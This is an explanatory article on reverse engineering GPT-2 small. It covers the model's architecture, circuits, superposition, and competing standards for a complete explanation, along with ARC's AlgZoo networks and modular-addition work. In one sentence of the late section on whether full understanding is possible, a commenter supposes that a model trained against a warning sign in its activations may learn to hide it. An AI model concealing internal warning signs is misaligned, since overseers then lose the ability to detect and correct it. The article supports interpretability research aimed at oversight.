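# GPT-2 small as a yardstick for the complete reverse engineering of language models

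## GPT-2 small and the argument built on it

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is the smallest of the four GPT-2 models, with about 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, are thousands of times larger. Given some text, GPT-2 small assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and it can produce writing by repeatedly picking a piece and adding it to the text. It has stayed in use because it became the favourite subject of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. Researchers have studied it more closely than almost any other language model, but no one can yet explain it fully.

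Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained all four models on about 8 million web pages, totaling 40 gigabytes of text. They collected the pages from Reddit links that had received at least three points from users, and excluded Wikipedia. The only training objective was to predict the next piece of text. Nobody programmed in rules of grammar or facts about the world, so no human designed or wrote down any methods the network uses to handle them.

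The field aims to recover that method. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe this aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, the informal outline of a program. Complete reverse engineering would therefore cover everything the network computes, not just a few chosen behaviours, though researchers disagree about the standard it would have to meet.

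### One sentence through the model

The best-known test case for GPT-2 small comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a sensible continuation is "Mary".

The tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Common words have their own token, while rarer ones are split into several, so the name "Dursley" becomes "D", "urs" and "ley". The example has 14 tokens, counting the comma, and the model can handle up to 1,024 at once. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a row of 768 numbers, in a large table. A second table has a row of 768 numbers for each position in the text, and the model adds the two rows. The sentence is now a grid of 14 positions by 768 numbers.

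That grid is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each performs two such additions, one from its attention heads and one from a block of neurons known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

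x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The final stream is therefore the embeddings plus 24 additions, apart from some rescaling along the way. Each component's contribution is a separate term in this sum, which makes the design appealing to reverse engineer. However, the terms are not independent, because what a late layer adds depends on everything the earlier layers have added.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer has 12 of them, and each works with short vectors of 64 numbers. At every position a head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, using the formula

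weights = softmax(query · key / √64)

where softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values according to those weights and writes the result into the stream at the current position. In the example, a head at the final "to" can fetch information from "Mary" in this way. It could not fetch anything from a later word, because attention in GPT-2 runs only backwards.

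The MLP works on each position separately. According to Modular's *Step 01*, a guide to building the model, it contains 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream. Each neuron multiplies the 768 numbers in the stream by its own 768 weights and sums the results. It then passes the total through a function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The result scales the neuron's output vector, another 768 numbers, which is then added to the stream.

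After the twelfth layer, the model compares the stream at the last position with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This gives 50,257 scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. Wang and colleagues ran the model on over 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John pattern and found that it gave the right name an average probability of 49% and ranked it above the other name 99.3% of the time.

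The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For one token it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 49% gives a loss of 0.71, a probability of 100% gives 0, and spreading probability evenly over the vocabulary gives 10.8. Ordinary prose is much harder to predict than the Mary-and-John sentences. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* runs the model on the opening sentence of the GPT-2 paper's abstract, which is 33 tokens long, and reports an average loss of 3.999, equivalent to a typical probability of about 1.8% for the right token.

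### Counting the parts

Twelve layers of 12 heads make 144 heads, and 12 layers of 3,072 neurons make 36,864 neurons. The parameters follow from the same dimensions.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention heads | 12 layers × 2,362,368 | 28,348,416 |
| MLPs | 12 layers × 4,722,432 | 56,669,184 |
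| Rescaling steps (layer norms) | 25 × 1,536 | 38,400 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

About 39 million parameters, nearly a third of the total, are embeddings. Another 85 million are in the layers, and two thirds of those are in the MLPs. This count includes the token table only once, although the model uses it at both the input and the output.

The GPT-2 paper gives the parameter count as 117 million, which OpenAI later acknowledged was an error. The TransformerLens notebook gives 80 million, a rough count that leaves out the embeddings.

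### Features, circuits, superposition and ablation

A **feature** is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents. For example, given the token "dog", a model may represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). Researchers often look for features as directions in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on a given text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a feature should both predict that a concept is present and affect the related behaviour when it is changed.

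Many neurons do not seem to stand for a single feature, which complicates reverse engineering. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each neuron of GPT-2 small, lists two machine-written explanations for one of them. The first is words that indicate personal names or locations, and the second combines a particular basketball player with runs of repeated numerals. Neither explanation has an accuracy score, so the mismatch may come from the labelling. But researchers have often found neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, and they call such neurons polysemantic.

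The leading explanation is **superposition**, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions. It computes h = Wx, where x holds the five features and h only two numbers, and reconstructs the features as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Overlapping features interfere, but if each is rarely active, two are seldom active at once, and the ReLU can remove small errors. Superposition would clearly be useful in GPT-2 small, whose 36,864 neurons all write into a stream 768 numbers wide. Barez and colleagues nonetheless class superposition in large language models as unproven, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

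A **circuit** is a set of connected parts of a network, either whole heads or individual features, that together produce one behaviour. In an induction circuit, for example, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a head in a later layer uses the marks to continue a repeated phrase. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "Jordan" after a second "Michael".

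**Ablation** means removing or replacing a part's activity to see how the output changes. When the TransformerLens notebook sets the activity of one first-layer head to zero, the loss on its 33-token sentence rises from 3.999 to 5.453, and the typical probability of the right token drops from about 1.8% to 0.4%. The head therefore matters a good deal on this sentence, but the rise in loss doesn't show what the head does. Wang and colleagues found that replacing activity with zero gave noisy results, since later parts may rely on a head's usual level of activity, so they used the head's average over similar sentences instead.

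### Why this model became the standard specimen

The first reason for using GPT-2 small was its availability. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts it as *gpt2* under the permissive MIT licence, and a full copy of the weights takes up 496 megabytes. That fits easily on a single graphics processor, so a student can repeat an experiment that would require the company's permission and a lot of hardware if done on a commercial model. However, OpenAI did not release the training data, so outsiders cannot check exactly what the model was trained on.

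GPT-2 small is also large enough to be interesting. Elhage and colleagues started with toy models of at most two layers and no MLPs, which cannot do much. GPT-2 small writes fluent English. Asked to continue "Hello, I'm a language model", it produced "a language for thinking, a language for expressing thoughts" in one of the samples on Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page. Another sample, about compilers, was fairly grammatical but made little sense. On the Children's Book Test, where the model chooses a missing word from ten candidates, Radford and colleagues measured 87.65% accuracy for common nouns, above the previous record of 85.7%, although they had not trained the model for the test.

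Shared tools then gave researchers more reason to keep choosing GPT-2 small. After leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, Neel Nanda was frustrated with the open-source tools available, so he wrote TransformerLens, a software library for recording and editing a model's activations. It now loads more than 9,000 models, and GPT-2 small is still the first example in its instructions. A newcomer who picks this model gets working code and earlier findings to compare against. Specialists were still publishing on it in late 2026, when *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it.

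The usual justification is an analogy with biology. Wang and colleagues compare detailed studies of one model to work on model organisms, which yields lessons that apply beyond a single species. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) likens GPT-2 small to guinea pigs and white mice, and adds that results well tested on GPT-2 small transfer easily to most large language models.

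### The yardstick argument

If GPT-2 small stands in for larger models, slow progress in explaining it suggests that they will be hard to explain too. Lee and Trott drew that inference for a general audience in 2023, in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*. They noted that five researchers had needed a 25-page paper to explain how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" rather than "John", and that the explanation was still far from complete. For instance, it did not cover how the model comes to predict a person's name at all, when "the valet" might fit a similar sentence better. They thought that finishing the explanation of that one word could take months or years, and the models behind ChatGPT were much larger and more complex. They concluded that people were unlikely to fully explain such systems any time soon.

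Set out in steps, the yardstick argument has four premises:

1. Researchers have put much effort into GPT-2 small.
2. They have explained only a small part of it.
3. Larger models are like it in the relevant ways.
4. The work of explaining a model grows with its size.

Therefore, the complete reverse engineering of a frontier model is very far off.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a related but harsher argument against the whole undertaking, blaming the meagre results of years of work on a flawed founding assumption. Someone who accepts the yardstick argument can still think the goal is sound but distant.

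A critic can doubt any of the four premises. Much of the effort may have gone into testing tools or tracing single behaviours, and little into explaining the whole model. The size of the explained part also depends on what counts as explained. Labelling every head is very different from giving an account that reproduces the model's predictions.

How closely GPT-2 small resembles larger models is an empirical question, and specialists expect different answers. Barez and colleagues warn that even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others. In that case, Rai and colleagues point out, each new model would need a great deal of separate work. If GPT-2 small proved unlike frontier models, it would be weaker evidence about them, but they would be no easier to explain.

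The premise that the work grows with a model's size doesn't specify how size is measured or how fast the work grows. By Lee and Trott's figures, GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, has about 1,400 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, 128 times as many neurons and 64 times as many heads. The work could grow in proportion to any of these, or faster, or more slowly. The argument also requires an assumption about how fast the work will go, because its premises concern the amount of work and its conclusion concerns time.

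## What would count as a complete explanation

The second premise of the yardstick argument requires a measure of how much researchers have explained. They use several, and the same work can do well on one and fail another. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), setting a standard for explanations involves three choices: which questions about the network an explanation must answer, what form it may take (such as a list of attention heads or a set of English sentences), and how to score its errors. Until someone makes these choices, the question of how much of GPT-2 small is understood has no answer.

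*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) broadly defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is extremely demanding, but a single useful fact might be enough to achieve a practical goal. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested prediction in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and had them predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. These agents did no better than others that had only read the transcript. Such a test doesn't show where an explanation is wrong, and the standards below concern the network's parts more directly.

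### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three tests for a circuit and applied them to their own circuit C, a set of 26 attention heads that handles the Mary-and-John sentences. To run C alone, they replaced the activity of every other head with its average. They then measured F, the average gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names. For the whole model M, F(M) is 3.56.

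**Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the job. A researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. **Completeness** is meant to catch this. For every subset K of the circuit,

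|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where ∖K means "with K removed". In other words, removing the same parts should do the same damage to the circuit as to the whole model. Removing the known circuit in the example leaves nothing of C, while M carries on with its second copy.

**Minimality** requires that for every part v of the circuit, there is some subset K for which removing both K and v gives a noticeably different score from removing K alone. In other words, |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| must be large for that K.

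All the heads passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1% of the model's total. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found only small gaps when they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the subset with the largest gap, they found one with a gap of 3.09, almost the model's entire score. The circuit was badly incomplete on this hardest test, even though it was 87% faithful.

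The circuit also did not have to account for the MLPs, which kept running throughout, or for the grammar of each sentence, which the averages preserved. Choices like these affect the score. In a survey cited in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers do the ablation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes that researchers state which inputs and interventions they are averaging over and give a confidence interval. That would make scores easier to compare, but researchers would still have to decide which inputs matter.

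### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can pass all three tests without anyone knowing what its parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test claims about what the parts compute. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about which properties of the input each part depends on. If the hypothesis is right, a part's activity on one input should be interchangeable with its activity on any other input that shares those properties. The researcher then makes all the swaps the hypothesis permits, at every level of the network at once, and measures how much performance drops.

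For example, suppose a network receives three numbers and has to determine whether either of the first two is greater than 3. One hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so replacing A's activity on (5, 6, 7) with its activity on (8, 0, 4) should not affect the output. C's activity can be replaced with its activity on any other input. If these swaps ruin the output, the hypothesis is incomplete.

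Redwood tried this on induction, the continuation of repeated phrases, in a two-layer model without MLPs. The standard account of the circuit recovered only 35% of the model's performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by allowing for more routes through the network and letting a head match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

Causal scrubbing can also be too lenient. It cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data, and it may overrate a hypothesis that omits a part that suppresses another. One author later admitted to being "pretty confused" about what the percentages meant, and could not tell whether a low score meant that an explanation had minor gaps or was useless. Buck Shlegeris, another Redwood researcher, concluded that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Someone else in the same discussion worried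 that the method was too strict.

Even a high score would not show that an explanation is the only one possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. Interpretability has similar problems. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations from networks with random weights, and several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour in toy models. The paper recommends running each method on a randomised copy of the network for comparison. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would support its causal claims.

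### Loss recovered, and why 98% can be poor

Much recent work tries to explain all of a layer's activity instead of a single behaviour. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features. The rewriting is imperfect, and the part it misses is the reconstruction error. To find out how much the error matters, researchers put the reconstruction back into the model and calculate

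loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original)

where L_ablated is the loss after setting the activations to zero. A score of 0% means that the reconstruction is no better than nothing, and 100% means that it is as good as the original.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, zeroing one layer's activations raises it to 12.00, and replacing them with the reconstruction raises it to only 2.18. The reconstruction's score is then (12.00 − 2.18) / (12.00 − 2.00), or 98.2%. Even with a score this high, the remaining gap can represent a lot of training, because each further reduction in loss takes more training than the one before. If the developers had to increase the training compute tenfold to get from 2.18 to 2.00, the model with the reconstruction performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

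The losses in this example are invented, but Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report a similar result in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on one layer of GPT-4. Its reconstruction scored 98.2%, but using it raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They think equivalent compute is the more natural measure, because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even a very poor reconstruction scores well. The score depends heavily on this baseline. If ablation in the invented example had raised the loss only to 4.00, the same reconstruction would have scored 91%.

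*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, and two sceptics, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, extends the problem to GPT-4. GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4 on this kind of scale, so an explanation of GPT-4 could score well while covering only what GPT-2 small can do. On the sceptics' rough figures, explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave something no better than GPT-3.5, so they wanted about 99%. Nanda found this compelling but wasn't convinced that the bar had to be so high. Much of the difference that matters for safety might lie in a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. Some of the lost performance might also come from the disruption that ablation causes rather than from a missing mechanism.

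A perfect reconstruction score wouldn't show that an explanation is complete either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active entry at a time could reproduce the activations exactly and reveal nothing about their structure. Each entry would just record one activation pattern.

### Simulating activations from written explanations

Someone still has to work out what the dictionary entries mean. One approach is to have a language model describe each neuron or entry in English, then have a language model predict its activity from the description alone. OpenAI used this approach in 2023 and scored each description by the correlation between predicted and true activity. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that more than 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, received high-scoring descriptions. But vague descriptions can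 also score well. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" gets a high score for this feature, even though it also covers many cases where the feature is inactive.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) set a harder test in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* by putting the predicted activations back into the model. They first replaced one MLP in Pythia 160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, with a transcoder, a sparse substitute trained to reproduce what a layer computes. That step alone raised the loss to the level of a version of Pythia trained on 25% of the data. They then had another language model read a description of each transcoder feature and a passage of text, and rate from zero to ten how active the feature should be. With these predictions in place, the model did about as badly as it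 did with the transcoder's output set to zero.

The descriptions weren't specific enough. The transcoder had 32,768 entries, and only 32 were active at a time. A predictor that wrongly switched on 1% of the inactive entries would add more than 300, ten times the correct number. The actual error rate was about 20%, or some 6,500 entries. Paulo and Belrose adjusted the predictions to bring the number down, but this also switched off many entries that should have been active. The result depended partly on this adjustment. When they based it on the true distribution of activity, the rewritten model beat the zero baseline, so a score of zero may slightly underrate the descriptions.

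### Compact proofs and estimates without sampling

An explanation might also be useful for proving things about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) look for proofs that a model's average accuracy, s, is at least some number b. They judge a proof by its tightness, b/s, and its length, roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate b from the weights. Running the model on every possible input gives a perfectly tight but very long proof. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof with little loss of tightness.

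Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by attending far more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the model as three separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
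| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The last proof is about 67 million times shorter than the first, but it guarantees much less. Because the explanation isn't exact, the proof must assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. These worst cases compound from one part of the network to the next, even when the actual errors are small, which is a serious obstacle for a model with 12 layers. Checking every input is also infeasible, since the number of possible full-length inputs to GPT-2 small has 4,815 digits.

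The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts estimates instead of proofs. For a model trained to minimise a loss, ARC holds that an explanation amounts to a "mechanistic estimate" of that loss, meaning one derived directly from the weights without running the network many times. The alternative is random sampling, which means running the model on N random inputs and averaging the losses. Its typical error is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss across inputs. If σ were 3, for example, 10,000 inputs would give the average loss to within about 0.03. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if its squared error is no larger for the same amount of computation.

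ARC conjectures that mechanistic methods can always do at least as well as sampling, and *Low probability estimation* suggests that this conjecture could supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Such methods would be useful in practice because sampling misses rare events, and so a thousand runs will probably not reveal a failure that happens once in a million. But in *AlgZoo*, ARC says that matching sampling on one of its test networks, which has 432 parameters, would be a major breakthrough, although it considers this easier than fully understanding the network.

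### A program that can talk

Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the review by Sharkey and colleagues, most wants a sketch of a program that could talk and that a person could write by hand, without training a network. None of these scores captures that. Bushnaq compares the problem to that of a 17th-century scholar faced with a Toyota Corolla, who would need a basic understanding of combustion engines and would not get it from a description of every plate and cable.

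Knowing the principles by which a model works is different from having a description of every part, and either is possible without the other. The weights of GPT-2 small describe every part exactly and reproduce its behaviour perfectly, but anyone can download them and still have no idea how the model writes English. Someone who had learned to write a program that talks might be unable to say what a particular neuron in GPT-2 small's seventh layer does.

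Bushnaq's demand is appealing, but it has no scoring rule. One person replied by asking how much performance the program could lose and how many lines it could have. Others doubted that a short program exists, because language models may be vast collections of rules of thumb. In that case, even a model that writes only simple children's stories might turn into many megabytes of tangled code. A contributor to the work on compact proofs defended measuring length, arguing that researchers should compress the record of everything the network does on its training data, not its list of weights, and that such compression goes together with understanding.

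Barez and colleagues treat completeness and human interpretability as separate dimensions of an explanation. The standards differ on both, and on how much of the model they usually cover.

| Standard | Usual scope | What researchers measure | Must a person understand the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, completeness, minimality | One behaviour | Change in performance when parts are removed | No |
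| Causal scrubbing | One behaviour | Performance left after the permitted swaps | No, but someone or something must state the hypothesis |
| Loss recovered | One layer, on ordinary text | Share of the ablation damage undone | No |
| Simulated activations | One layer, on ordinary text | Rise in loss | Yes |
| Compact proof | A whole model on a defined task | Guaranteed performance and length of proof | No |
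| Mechanistic estimate | A whole model on defined inputs | Error for a given amount of computation | No |
| Hand-written program | Language in general | Nothing agreed | Yes |

### Whether full understanding is possible

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks but concedes that it is far off. Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's autoencoder, writes that all existing techniques score "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics anyone can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker metrics. Gao's suggestions for stricter tests include causal scrubbing and replacing activations with simulated ones. In the Pythia experiment, a serious attempt at the second scored close to zero.

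This makes the yardstick argument harder to apply. If every technique scores zero, researchers cannot tell from the score whether they have explained a hundredth of GPT-2 small or half of it, or whether they are getting faster. Weaker metrics can measure progress, but explanations with large gaps also score above zero on them.

A commenter on Gao's post objected that the goal itself is unattainable. If full understanding means that one person can answer every question about a system, it is impossible because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no human mind can hold it all. Letting the person answer one question at a time, with no time limit, doesn't solve the problem. To answer even one question perfectly, they must show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network would overturn the answer, so they would again have to account for all the detail. The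 commenter had once been more hopeful about accepting good arguments that fall short of proof, but networks make this hard in practice. Later parts compensate when an earlier part is removed, which is called self-repair, and some heads push against the right answer. A goal reduced this far would also differ little from "pragmatic" interpretability, which looks for any useful knowledge of a model's internals. The commenter still wanted most of the research to continue, and mainly disliked presenting a probably impossible goal as its purpose.

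Gao had accepted in the post that full understanding might be impossible and that nobody has a watertight definition of it, but argued that researchers can make progress without one, just as developers have made AI systems far more capable without agreeing on a definition of general intelligence. Another commenter argued that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less. If developers train a model against a warning sign found in its activations, the model may learn to hide the sign, whereas a deeper understanding might let them fix the cause. The commenter also thought the ambitious approach was worth pursuing if it could produce results after ten years, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. These are good reasons to do the research, but they don't show that a complete explanation exists.

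A more direct answer is that no person has to keep the whole explanation in mind. Redwood's researchers were interested in uses that involve manipulating explanations formally, without any human or AI understanding them. ARC likewise wants an algorithm, not a person, to calculate the estimate from the explanation. This deals with the limits of human memory but leaves the problem of hidden structure. Compact proofs handle hidden structure by assuming the worst about it, which sharply lowered the accuracy they could guarantee for the tiny transformers. A further warning in the dialogue with Nanda is that even a program that explained 100% of a model's performance, and was understandable line by line, might contain interactions that nobody had foreseen.

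The objection is therefore strongest against a perfect account of every part. It is much weaker against knowledge of principles, which can be compact and can tolerate exceptions. But because such knowledge allows for exceptions, it cannot guarantee that a model has no dangerous ones. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post raised a possible middle case, in which researchers might find a valid explanation for each small region of the data but none that holds for all of it.

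## Smaller networks, explained and unexplained

Researchers have also tried to explain networks much smaller than GPT-2 small. The difficulty of explaining a network doesn't rise smoothly with its size.

| What the network does | Parameters | Best explanation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the second-largest of 2 numbers | 10 | Full, by ARC's standard |
| Finds the second-largest of 3 numbers | 32 | More or less full, by the same standard |
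| Finds the second-largest of 10 numbers | 432 | Partial, despite substantial effort |
| Adds two numbers modulo 113 | About 227,000 | A known algorithm, with disputes over the details |
| Predicts English text and code, with one layer | 2.9 million | Partial, with tens of millions of connections left to interpret |
| Predicts web text, with 12 layers (GPT-2 small) | 124 million | Partial |

### Finding the second-largest number

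The three smallest networks in the table belong to *AlgZoo*, a collection that ARC released in January 2026 as a test of whether neural networks can be fully understood. The collection covers four simple tasks, and its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC spent by far the most time on the task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. According to the docs.rs documentation for the software library *candle-mi 0.1.8*, the other tasks are finding the position of the median, finding the median itself, and measuring the longest cycle in a permutation.

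The second-largest networks are recurrent, which means that they read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden values after each. If h holds the hidden values and x is the next number, the update is

h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

where W_hh and W_hi are tables of weights. After the last number, a third table turns h into one score per position, and the highest score is the answer. With d hidden values and n numbers, the tables contain d² + d + nd weights. The smallest case has two of each, which makes 10.

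ARC built a perfect version of this network by hand. Call the hidden values p and q. After the first number, x₀, they are

p = ReLU(x₀), q = ReLU(−x₀)

so p − q always equals x₀. The second number, x₁, changes them to

p′ = ReLU(x₁ − p + q) = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)

q′ = ReLU(−x₁ + p − q) = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The first position scores p′ − q′, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the second scores the negative of that. The first position therefore scores higher exactly when x₀ is the smaller number, and so the second-largest of the two. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, for example, the hidden values go from (3, 0) to (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the position of the 3.

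The trained network has weights with the same signs but less tidy sizes. The gap between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane. ARC showed that the gap always has the right sign in four of these regions. The other two contain the line where x₀ = x₁, and in those regions a₀ and a₁ agree to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the two inputs are nearly equal. It errs on about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 input in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Estimating the rate that precisely from random inputs would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

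ARC used a standard called surprise accounting to decide whether this was a full understanding. It adds up, in bits, the coincidences in the weights that must be taken as given and whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy after the explanation. A yes-or-no check adds one bit. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights added 14 bits, comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions added 4, and finding them nearly equal in the other two added about 22, for a total of about 40. The explanation is full if this total is no more than the amount of optimisation that training used to select the network. ARC thinks this is plausible, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, but it did not calculate the amount of optimisation exactly.

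Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps the network takes. For the 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. It roughly matched the efficiency of random sampling and considered the network more or less fully understood, though it was less sure than before. ARC also used the analysis to build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

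The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. For this network, ARC looked for features instead, and found that five neurons approximately track maxima. Suppose the network has read 2, 9, 4 and 7. One neuron holds the largest number before the latest one, which is 9. Another holds the overall maximum minus the latest number, 9 − 7 = 2. A third holds the same difference with the 9 left out, 7 − 7 = 0. Since leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, 9 must be the largest number and 7 the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

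But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to its handmade design, and most of the 11 neurons it had not explained were densely connected. It also had no way to handle the errors in its approximations, which were larger for more complicated neurons. ARC had a good idea of how a network might do the task, but it could not deduce how often the trained network would succeed.

Two readers attempted the challenge in the comments. One fitted a formula to four neurons, using the largest number so far, the second-largest and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the neurons' activity, but the reader considered it far from a complete explanation by ARC's standard and had only partly worked out how the weights produced the behaviour. The other, Martin Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and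 later described the hidden values as moving along a spiral that encodes position. Keane was asked to turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy and reported getting close.

ARC has not announced a solution either. The abstract of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), describes such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" and mentions no newly solved one. ARC has found estimation methods that beat sampling for wide MLPs with random weights, and is trying to extend them to trained networks. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve these methods, says they break down as networks get deeper. The contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, offers at least $100,000 in prizes but still concerns only untrained networks with random weights.

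### Modular addition

The standard example of a successfully reverse-engineered network is about 500 times smaller than GPT-2 small. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so there were only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network trained on 30% of them and, after a long period of poor results on the rest, learned to answer those too.

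Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k. It can then add two angles with the usual trigonometric identities, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The score for each possible answer c is approximately a weighted sum of waves,

score(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every wave peaks at the right answer, where a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of 113. One wave alone would also give high scores to some wrong answers, but waves with different values of k give high scores to different wrong answers. The network used five waves, and the formula explained about 95% of the variation in its scores.

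*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues, showed that this explanation does not cover every similar network, because some learn a different method. The "clock" method adds the angles by multiplying sines and cosines. The "pizza" method takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which lies in the direction (x + y)/2, and works out the sum from that. If the points are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and gives little information, so the network also needs other values of k. Small changes in the architecture or training settings could change which method a network learned, and some networks used both.

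Earlier work had established what the MLP computed, but not how. Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues explained this step in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). They showed that each neuron in a pizza-type network contributes something like a thin rectangle, and that together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the clock and pizza methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

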